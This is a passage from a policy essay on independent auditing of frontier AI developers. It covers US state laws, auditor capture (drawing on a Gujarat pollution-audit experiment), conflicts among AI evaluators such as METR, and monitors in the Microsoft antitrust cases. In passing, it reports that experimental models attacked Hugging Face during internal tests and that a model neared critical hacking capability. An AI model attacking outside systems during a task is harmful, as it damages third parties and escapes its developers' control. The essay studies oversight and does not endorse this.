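| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Broadly similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
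| EU Code of Practice | In use; several US developers have signed | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; serious incidents within days | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord's signatories will therefore have hired their voluntary auditors at least a year before any state requires them to. New York has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

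The penalties vary much more than the duties. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Against the illustrative $100 million gain from an early launch, neither fine would deter a company that cared only about money, however good its auditor was. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose them. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Among these four regimes, only the EU's penalty is comparable in scale to the competition fines for breaking commitments that a trustee monitors.

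Outsiders have already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group would have had much more trouble spotting a false statement in a published assessment.

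An audit will help with that, but perhaps less than one might expect. OpenAI's blueprint draws on the three state laws and includes an annual independent audit. Khan observes that the auditor would test whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. She suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version of the report with a regulator. She worries, too, that if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system works, developers could spend years without either in effect.

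Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, and there are signs of this at OpenAI. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, and it can be penalized for breaking it. Its older Preparedness Framework is stricter. In that one, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with third parties on testing. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework omits the commitment to stop, and that on third parties OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also applies mostly to models released outside the company, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental ones in internal tests. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the older framework, and it paused some training when a model called Astra approached critical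 ability in hacking. But an auditor who checked only the legally enforceable framework would miss the stricter commitments in the older one.

### The argument over self-regulation

Some people think the accord is right to do without a regulator. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions in frontier AI governance unanswered. The best argument for this view is speed. Companies can rewrite a voluntary standard in a week. A US agency that wants to change a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, which can be very slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the critical incidents that companies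 must report. AI models change far more in four years than computer networks do.

OpenAI's record supports this argument only in part. On 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the company announced new safeguards and slower training, and no legislature could have moved that fast. Yet these changes came after an accident, and the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite writing that it would review the document at least once a year.

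Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He was writing for the Brookings Institution, whose donors include Google and Meta, two of the companies he criticises. His objection fits the text of the accord, in which the developer decides what its controls are for and the auditor checks whether they work as intended. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

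Competition makes the problem worse because it raises G. If a rival launches early without doing the tests, a careful developer loses more by doing them. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found this reasoning in Anthropic's safety policy, in which Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. That may be sensible for one company acting alone, but it means the promise lasts only as long as other developers keep equivalent safeguards. A law that binds all developers removes much of the reason to defect.

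The two camps are closer than they look, since a public authority can enforce standards that companies helped to write. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the standards process AI executives have proposed, but bring in officials and civil society and make the results enforceable. Bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a bad recession, are a working example. Ayobami recounts that banks designed their own test scenarios before the 2008 financial crisis. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve has supplied the scenarios, though banks can still run them through their own models. An AI authority could likewise decide which dangers every developer must test for and receive the auditor's report directly, while leaving developers to work out how to run the tests.

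## Can a trustee stay independent of the company that pays it?

An authority that receives an auditor's report directly still depends on what the auditor put in it. A monitor can drift towards the interests of the company it checks, which is known as capture, and soften its report without anyone taking a bribe or lying. Capture can start because the company chooses the monitor, pays its fee or may offer it future work, or because the two grow close through long contact.

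### How an honest monitor drifts

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and asks five evaluators how they would assess it. All five are honest, but they disagree about how much testing is enough, because the science is young. Four want at least another month of tests, and the fifth thinks the existing tests are sufficient. If the developer hires the fifth, the report may be sincere, but it will be more favourable than most experts would have written. The developer can get the same result by choosing which questions the evaluator answers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for a broader endorsement of the system.

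The fee limits what a monitor can look at. If the developer takes the lowest bid, the winner will often be the evaluator that planned the fewest tests, and it can't report problems it didn't test for. Payment also affects how people interpret ambiguous evidence. If a model misbehaves in two test runs out of a hundred, the cause might be a badly built test or a real danger. An evaluator who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to favor the first explanation.

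Even when a trustee's fee is fixed and already paid, the hope of a renewal, a consulting contract or a job can bias its report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron paid Andersen roughly $50 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston office that ran the audit, so losing it would have hurt that office far more than the firm as a whole.

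Closeness to a developer's staff erodes an evaluator's independence gradually. Over a year in the developer's offices, she meets people who are mostly competent and mean well. Their explanations for odd results usually turn out to be right, so she checks the next one less carefully. Eventually she stops asking why the alarm threshold is so high, because everyone around her regards it as normal. But she also learns which logs matter and whom to ask about them, so replacing evaluators every few months would lose much of what makes them useful.

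### Monitors who find too much

A monitor can also be biased against the company. A monitor who bills by the hour earns more by widening the investigation. Apple made this complaint about its court-appointed monitor in 2013. An unscrupulous monitor could threaten a harsh report to get a higher fee.

Other monitors may favour the authority. A supermarket chain might need a trustee once in a decade, while the European Commission approves trustees regularly, and only a handful of firms do the work. A trustee who wants another appointment therefore has more reason to please the Commission than the company. If officials already suspect the chain of running down its stores, the trustee may be quick to conclude that a broken freezer was sabotaged.

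This pull towards the authority is unfair to some companies, but it also helps stop the companies that pay trustees from capturing them. The auditors under the September 2026 accord will feel no such pull, because their repeat customers are the six companies that signed it and no authority approves their appointment.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

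Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The other rules looked strict: auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

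Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
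- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on visits they didn't announce.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

The team also had the colleges repeat the auditors' readings at some plants in the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that the plant was within the limit in 29% of their readings.

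The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the fund paid them. So the old arrangement caused much of the misreporting, and replacing a few bad auditors would not have fixed it. The result is encouraging because some psychologists had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Even with better incentives, though, auditors put 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

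Plants in the new system then polluted less: about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Plants responded to accurate reports only where the regulator was likely to act on them, so honest auditors would do much less to make a company keep a voluntary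 promise, which no regulator enforces.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A fixed fee doesn't help much if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay without checks only gives the auditor more money. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. But they followed it for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

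### What supply-chain audits add

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

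These results fit the worries about payment and closeness, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned the auditors at random. A factory that an auditor has already visited may also have fewer violations because it fixed the ones she found.

The findings of both studies apply best to promises that a second team can recheck. Two teams can read the same access logs for model weights and compare their answers, much as two laboratories can test the same waste water. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so a check like the one in Gujarat can't easily show that one of them softened its report.

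The markets also differ in size. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample each year, but if only two firms can assess a frontier model competently, random assignment can only choose between those two. Learning a developer's systems also takes far longer than sampling waste water. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may work better in complex settings like financial auditing.

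### What one bad report costs the monitor

Suppose an audit firm has a one-year contract with a developer and hopes for a four-year renewal that would bring $4 million in profit. It discovers that nobody read the alerts from the developer's monitoring system for six weeks. It can report this plainly, or it can describe "an opportunity to improve response times". A soft report pays when

(S − P) × V > E × L

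where S and P are the chances of getting the future work after a soft report and a plain one, V is what that work is worth, E is the chance that someone exposes the soft report, and L is what the firm loses if they do.

Suppose the firm has a 90% chance of renewal after a soft report and a 40% chance after a plain one. The plain report then costs it an average of 0.5 × $4 million, or $2 million. If exposure would cost $10 million and has a 5% chance of happening, the soft report costs an average of $0.5 million. The firm is therefore $1.5 million better off on average with the soft report. The next table shows what happens when the arrangement changes, again with illustrative numbers.

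| Arrangement | Average cost of a plain report | Average cost of a soft report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and renews | 0.5 × $4m = $2m | 0.05 × $10m = $0.5m | Soft, by $1.5m |
| Fixed term with no renewal | 0.5 × $2m = $1m | $0.5m | Soft, by $0.5m |
| Pooled fees, and the pool picks the auditor | 0.05 × $4m = $0.2m | $0.5m | Plain, by $0.3m |
| Random checks by a second firm | $2m | 0.25 × $10m = $2.5m | Plain, by $0.5m |
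| All three changes | 0.05 × $2m = $0.1m | $2.5m | Plain, by $2.4m |

Under the fixed term, the firm can't hope for renewal, but it still wants work from other developers, worth $2 million in this example, and they may prefer an auditor known to be lenient. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant left the same incentive in place. With pooled fees, the developer can complain to the fund, but in this example the complaint lowers the firm's chance of more work by only five percentage points. Random checks raise the chance of exposure to one in four.

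Few auditors would deliberately make this calculation, but firms that write lenient reports keep more clients, so over time they may take over the market even if nobody makes it.

The table's figures also depend on exposure being expensive for the firm. A pollution auditor in Gujarat could lose its certificate, but AI evaluators are not licensed. If exposure cost the firm only $1 million, a soft report would cost it $0.25 million on average under random checks alone, far less than it would lose if its contract were not renewed.

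### Few evaluators, with many ties to developers

Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum describes the field of outside assessors as "relatively nascent". *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Developers had done 68% of these evaluations themselves, and the few outside evaluators often worked with several developers.

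This scarcity gives evaluators some protection, because a developer will struggle to replace one after a dispute, but the protection is limited because the evaluator will also struggle to find another developer to work for. A larger market would help. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law that would require independent oversight, would create one and attract engineers and auditors.

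For now, evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that one person working on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR had disclosed. Another contributor to METR's work had recently left OpenAI and was credited on a report that assessed OpenAI, among other developers. Neither fact shows that anyone biased a finding, and people who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems.

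Evaluators that take no fee from a developer still need its permission to work. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers get days rather than weeks with a new model, and often share a connection that limits how many queries they can run. METR also receives computing credits from developers, according to Hatheway. An unpaid evaluator that expects a harsh report to reduce its time with the next model faces the same choice as the audit firm in the example.

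METR's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can stay independent despite this dependence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI-driven research in an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, Anthropic gave METR more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. That is only one evaluator and one developer, though, and the public can't see which evaluators a developer decided not to invite.

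Anthropic also kept the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether METR was too kind or too harsh. METR had secured the right to tell readers that this evidence was removed.

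An evaluator that works with several developers has less to lose from offending any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so METR could still have written the report if one of them had withdrawn.

Embedding monitors in a company creates a risk that they become too close to its staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if the rules for accountants applied to it, and concludes that it can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That conclusion seems too strong given METR's May review. But METR wrote the review before its staff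 moved into Anthropic's offices, and the supply-chain audits suggest that closeness becomes a concern after repeated visits.

The opposite bias is also possible. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the growth of many evaluators to donors in the effective altruism movement, some of whom regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Those donors might be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report. Bak-Coleman worries more about donors' financial stakes in AI companies, which would encourage reassuring reports instead.

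### Who should write the rules?

The accord doesn't define "independent", specify who is qualified to assess a developer or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. By October, Just Security's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) was raising "inconvenient questions" about outside assessments. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN called for rules in Federal News Network and argued that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

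Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and A-LIGN sells audits too. Strict entry requirements would keep out some of their competitors. Sullivan's point about undercutting is still a good one, since in Gujarat the going price for an audit had fallen below the cost of doing it properly. But Gujarat's auditors also had qualifications and certificates, and they filed false reports anyway. Of Desai's proposals, the independent quality review is most like something that worked there, provided the reviewer repeats some of the tests and doesn't just read the paperwork.

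Evaluators have started writing standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter in September with more than 100 signatories. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. That addresses the renewal problem directly, but the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money.

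Bak-Coleman points out gaps in the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1. The question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to start next month, can answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and a trustee under the European Commission's model mandate faces restrictions on working for the company afterwards.

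AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling a developer's evaluator, though it bars the developer from doing so. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as an embedded assessor. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a rival's investment could make an assessment of OpenAI unfairly harsh.

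Anthropic's first embedded evaluator would struggle to meet the Forum's conditions. On 18 September, the day the letter came out, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later set a somewhat different test, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but the people running the Anthropic account may feel they can't, as at Andersen. Accenture also has reason to hope for favorable findings because its programmers rely on Claude Code.

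Even with stricter conflict rules, the developer could still choose easy questions. Apollo Research, another evaluator, suggests a partial solution in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It is harder to be vague about whether a particular claim is true, but the developer could still make claims that are easy to confirm.

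When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, but pointed out that neither existed yet. Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a pool in 2025. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them between developers.

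This is close to the assignment and payment rules that Duflo and colleagues tested, except that the fund would choose assessors rather than draw them at random. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, so its founding rules would have to stop developers from influencing its choices. Developers would also still control access to their models. Unless they had to admit whichever assessor the fund chose, they could favour lenient assessors by giving them more time and better tools.

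A pool would also need someone to repeat a random share of the assessors' work, as the engineering colleges did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is one candidate, since it doesn't depend on developers' fees and already has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results could withdraw.

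## What did monitors achieve in the Microsoft cases?

Microsoft's obligations were legally binding, so it couldn't withdraw when it disliked what its monitors found. Between 2002 and 2014, a monitoring trustee checked its compliance in the EU, a technical committee checked it in the United States, and Microsoft itself checked whether it was keeping a promise about web browsers.

The trustee and the committee dealt with much the same problem. In a typical office at the time, each employee had a Windows PC, and a shared computer called a work group server stored files, ran the printers and checked passwords. PCs and servers exchange messages under fixed rules called protocols. A company that wanted to sell a rival server had to know Microsoft's protocols in detail, or its server might reject a password that Windows would accept.

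### The EU trustee

In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its market power, partly by withholding its protocols from makers of rival servers. The Commission ordered Microsoft to give them complete and accurate specifications of these protocols on reasonable terms within 120 days.

Microsoft took far longer than that. The Commission held off enforcement until December 2004, when a court refused to suspend the order. Microsoft at first argued that it didn't have to show the Commission extensive technical documentation. *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) records that Microsoft's early terms gave a potential licensee eight hours to examine the documentation, then barred the engineers who had seen it from working on communications protocols for a year. In March 2005 Microsoft maintained that it was "in full compliance".

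Neil Barrett, a computer scientist, became the trustee that October, eighteen months after the decision. He was one of four candidates Microsoft had proposed. His mandate was a contract with Microsoft, on terms the European Commission had approved. Microsoft paid for his services, and he hired two technical advisers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *EC Eases Scrutiny in 2004 Microsoft Antitrust Case* (2009).

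In November the Commission gave Microsoft until 15 December to comply or face penalties of up to €2 million a day. Microsoft revised the documentation, and Barrett examined whether a programming team could use the new version in a real development project. He concluded that it was "totally unfit at this stage for its intended purpose" and that any team that tried would be "wholly and completely unable to proceed". The Commission's announcement, reprinted as *Microsoft hangt een dagelijkse boete boven het hoofd bij niet-uitvoering besluit*, reports his conclusions but not his procedure.

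The Commission had also wanted the trustee to see Microsoft's source code, because it thought only a comparison with the code could settle a dispute about whether the specifications were complete and accurate. That comparison and Barrett's practical standard can be used to find different faults. For example, a description of 500 messages might match the code exactly but still be useless if it doesn't explain when to send each one.

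In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million on Microsoft, or €1.5 million for each of the 187 days up to 20 June. The Commission relied on advice from Barrett and a second outside adviser, TAEUS, and Microsoft had access to all their reports, according to the European Commission's *12 juli* (2006).

Microsoft objected that the problem was unclear requirements, not a failure to comply. In its *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), the company said it had received a clear definition of the requirements only that April. It said it had since met six deadlines set by the trustee and the Commission, and had more than 300 employees working on the seventh. The Commission replied that the obligations had been specific all along.

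Microsoft had a point that "complete and accurate" was imprecise, since engineers can disagree about how much explanation a competent reader needs, but that doesn't excuse documentation that nobody could use. Once Microsoft had a detailed definition and a schedule, it delivered much faster. By November 2006, Barrett and Microsoft had finished reviewing and editing more than 100 documents, totaling 8,500 pages, according to Microsoft (2006). EUbusiness (2007) reported that Barrett was still testing the documentation the following March.

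### Putting a price on the information

Microsoft also had to charge reasonable prices, and it is harder to check whether a price is reasonable than whether a specification is accurate. In May 2005 the company and the Commission negotiated pricing principles, and Barrett's mandate required him to use them. He had to consider whether Microsoft had created each protocol or was using a public standard, whether the protocol was innovative, and what comparable technology cost. Microsoft couldn't charge for the advantage a rival gained simply from being able to work with the dominant operating system.

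Barrett reviewed Microsoft's claims of innovation, compared its technology with other companies' and analysed a hypothetical business plan for building a rival product. According to EUbusiness, the Commission concluded that a very large part of the unpatented information was not innovative. Microsoft cut its prices several times. In October 2007 it replaced the royalty for access to the documentation without a patent licence, which was 0.5% of a licensee's net revenues, with a single payment of €10,000.

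The Commission imposed a second penalty, of €899 million, for the 488 days before that change. SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission* (2012) reported that the General Court cut it to €860 million because the Commission had allowed Microsoft to restrict open-source distribution for part of the period. The two penalties came to about €1.14 billion.

Barrett's harsh reports are some evidence against the fear that a trustee will favour the company that proposes and pays him. Microsoft complained of the opposite bias, alleging "inappropriate contacts" between Barrett and its competitors. The Commission responded by publishing the decision that defined his role, according to Out-Law's *European Commission defends role of Microsoft Trustee*. Some contact was part of the job, since the Commission had planned for rivals to ask the trustee for opinions. A trustee who never talks to rivals would also find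 it hard to judge whether they can use a document. But Microsoft had a legitimate interest in knowing what rivals told Barrett, so that it could respond.

### Why a court struck down the trustee's powers

In September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld nearly all of the 2004 decision, including the fine, but annulled the main provisions on the trustee.

The judges accepted that the Commission could hire an outside expert and give the expert information it had gathered using its own powers. They objected to ordering Microsoft to open its documents, premises, staff and source code to someone who could act independently of the Commission. The trustee could start work on his own initiative or at a rival's request, and his access had no time limit. As the Court of First Instance (2007) noted, companies can challenge the Commission's own investigations in court. The law gave those investigative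 powers to the Commission, which couldn't make Microsoft grant them to a private person.

The Commission agreed that it couldn't delegate its powers but denied that it had done so. It described the arrangement as consensual, since Microsoft could refuse a request from the trustee and the Commission would then decide whether to use its own powers. The judges answered that a consensual arrangement wouldn't have needed an order. They also pointed out that Microsoft had risked periodic penalties if it didn't propose a suitable trustee within 30 days.

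The judges found no law that let the Commission charge Microsoft for monitoring. They added that enforcement must not depend on the company's willingness or ability to pay. This concern is separate from capture, because even a trustee whom nobody could influence might have to stop work if the company stopped paying.

Merger trustees avoid this problem because the companies agree to them. An AI developer could likewise agree to give a trustee every power that the judges objected to. An authority would need a law that allowed it to impose such a trustee on an unwilling developer.

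The Commission then had to fix the arrangement while the dispute over prices continued. Two weeks after the judgment, it used its own powers to formally request everything Microsoft had given directly to Barrett and his team, which put the material on the Commission's file. Law Gazette's *Applicant software company found to have abused dominant position* recounts that Microsoft later challenged the use of the trustee's reports. The General Court still upheld most of the penalty.

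The Commission also repaid Microsoft what it had spent on the trustee and paid for his further work from the EU budget. In March 2009 it abolished the post and switched to hiring experts as needed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009 on the deletion of Article 7* (2009) cites as reasons EU procurement rules and the fact that outside experts could provide advice of similar quality. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009) also cites changes in Microsoft's behaviour and better opportunities for rivals to sue in national courts.

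If the experts' advice was as good as the trustee's, the Commission had needed Barrett's expertise more than it needed a trustee. Another firm, OTR, had already reported to the Commission on the documentation in June 2005, months before Barrett's appointment. By 2009, however, the most demanding work was over, so occasional advice may have been enough only because it followed a full-time trustee's work.

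### The American technical committee

The American case ended in a settlement, which became a court judgment in November 2002. Section III.E required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows PCs used to communicate with its servers. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly considered this section essential because the rest of the judgment would matter less as more software moved from PCs to servers.

The judgment set up a committee of three software experts to help enforce it. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third, subject to the court's approval. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, members couldn't have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year, or work for either for two years afterwards. The process started much sooner than in Europe. Microsoft's document archive, *U.S. Antitrust Case*, lists a résumé from January 2003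 for one nominee, Edward Stritter.

Microsoft paid the members and gave them an office on its campus. They could hire staff, interview employees, inspect documents and study the source code. In return, they signed confidentiality agreements and could make no public statements about their work. They could report their findings to the government, but the government couldn't use these as evidence in an enforcement case or call the members to testify.

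That last rule probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk. It also meant that if the committee found a violation, the government would have to prove it again with other evidence before a judge could punish Microsoft for contempt. In Europe, Barrett's reports were used directly in the case for a penalty.

The committee's engineers first tested the documentation by building prototype software from it. They recorded each fault, such as a missing step or an error in the text, as a "technical documentation issue". Later the committee moved engineers from prototypes to reading the documents directly, according to the DOJ Antitrust Division. The number of new faults then rose, which the US Department of Justice called "entirely expected" because closer reading finds more faults.

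A fault count depends on how hard people look as well as on the quality of the documents. Suppose ten engineers find 50 faults in a month, and after a rewrite twenty engineers find 90. The total has nearly doubled, but the average per engineer has fallen from 5 to 4.5. The US Department of Justice proposed comparing the number and seriousness of the faults that engineers found when building software from the old and rewritten documents. Incident counts at AI developers call for the same caution, since the developer that looks hardest may report the most.

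Finding faults didn't guarantee that Microsoft fixed them quickly. More than three years into the judgment, the US Department of Justice reported concerns that Microsoft couldn't use the committee's work to improve its documentation promptly. Microsoft offered licensees its server source code at no extra cost, and in May 2006 it agreed to rewrite the documentation to a common specification. The rewrite helped, and a status report filed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007) found that Microsoft was maintaining quality and keeping up with new faults.

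The work still outlasted one deadline after another:

| When | What happened to the judgment |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | The judgment took effect, with most provisions due to expire in November 2007 |
| May 2006 | Microsoft and the government agreed to extend the protocol section to November 2009, with an option to continue until 2012 |
| January 2008 | The judge extended other expiring provisions to November 2009 |
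| April 2009 | The judge agreed to a joint request to extend the judgments to May 2011 |
| May 2011 | The judgments expired |

In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended court oversight of Microsoft by two years, blaming "extreme and unforeseen delay" in producing usable documentation (eWeek, *Microsoft Gets Two More Years of Court Oversight*). A group of states had wanted five more years, which the federal government opposed. Four months before the oversight finally expired, she still called progress on the documentation's faults "very key" (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2011).

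Extending a judgment is a weak penalty for delay. It prolongs supervision and its costs, but Microsoft lost far less than it would have under a European daily penalty. Microsoft (2006) also promised to keep licensing the protocols voluntarily after the judgment expired, so it didn't think ending the duty was worth fighting for.

### The missing browser screen

In December 2009 Microsoft settled another EU case, this one over including its Internet Explorer browser with Windows. It promised to show European users a screen where they could choose a rival browser. The Commission made the promise binding until 2014 but left Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

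In May 2011 Microsoft released Windows 7 Service Pack 1, a package of updates, without the choice screen. At the end of that year, Microsoft told the Commission that it was keeping its promise. The screen was missing for more than 14 months, and about 15.3 million users didn't see it, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013).

Microsoft disclosed the lapse in July 2012 and blamed a "technical error", according to Datamation's *Microsoft Pays Hefty Fine for Violating EU Browser Choice*. It is unclear who noticed the lapse first. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013) announced a fine of €561 million, or about €37 per affected user.

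The browser choice screen was much easier to check than 8,500 pages of documentation. Someone could have set up a European PC with the service pack and looked for the screen, without seeing any source code. But a single test in 2010, when the screen first appeared, would have missed the later lapse, so a monitor would have had to repeat the test after each major update.

If the cause was an honest mistake, the people who assured the Commission may have believed what they wrote. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a new version of a model without a safeguard that protected the old one. Self-reporting would reveal the omission only if someone at the developer had checked the new version.

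### How far can the three cases be compared?

| | EU trustee | US technical committee | Browser choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Barrett and his advisers, alongside other experts | Three experts and their staff | Microsoft |
| What they checked | Documentation and prices | Mainly documentation | Whether a screen appeared |
| Main sanction | Daily penalties totalling €1.14 billion | Longer supervision, with contempt in reserve | A single fine of €561 million |
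| What happened | Major revision about a year after Barrett's appointment, then lower prices | Rewrite agreed in 2006, faults still open in 2011 | Breach lasted more than 14 months |

The outside experts clearly found problems that were missing from Microsoft's own assurances. Nine months after Microsoft declared itself in full compliance, Barrett found its documentation unusable. This comparison is more convincing than the one with the browser case because Microsoft's declaration and Barrett's finding concern the same obligation.

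The contrast between Europe and the United States is harder to interpret. The Americans had a three-year head start and full access to the source code, but the documentation improved substantially only after the Commission began threatening daily penalties. This fits the earlier point that detection alone does little to deter violations. In the browser case, the Commission could impose a huge fine, but nobody it had appointed was looking for a breach.

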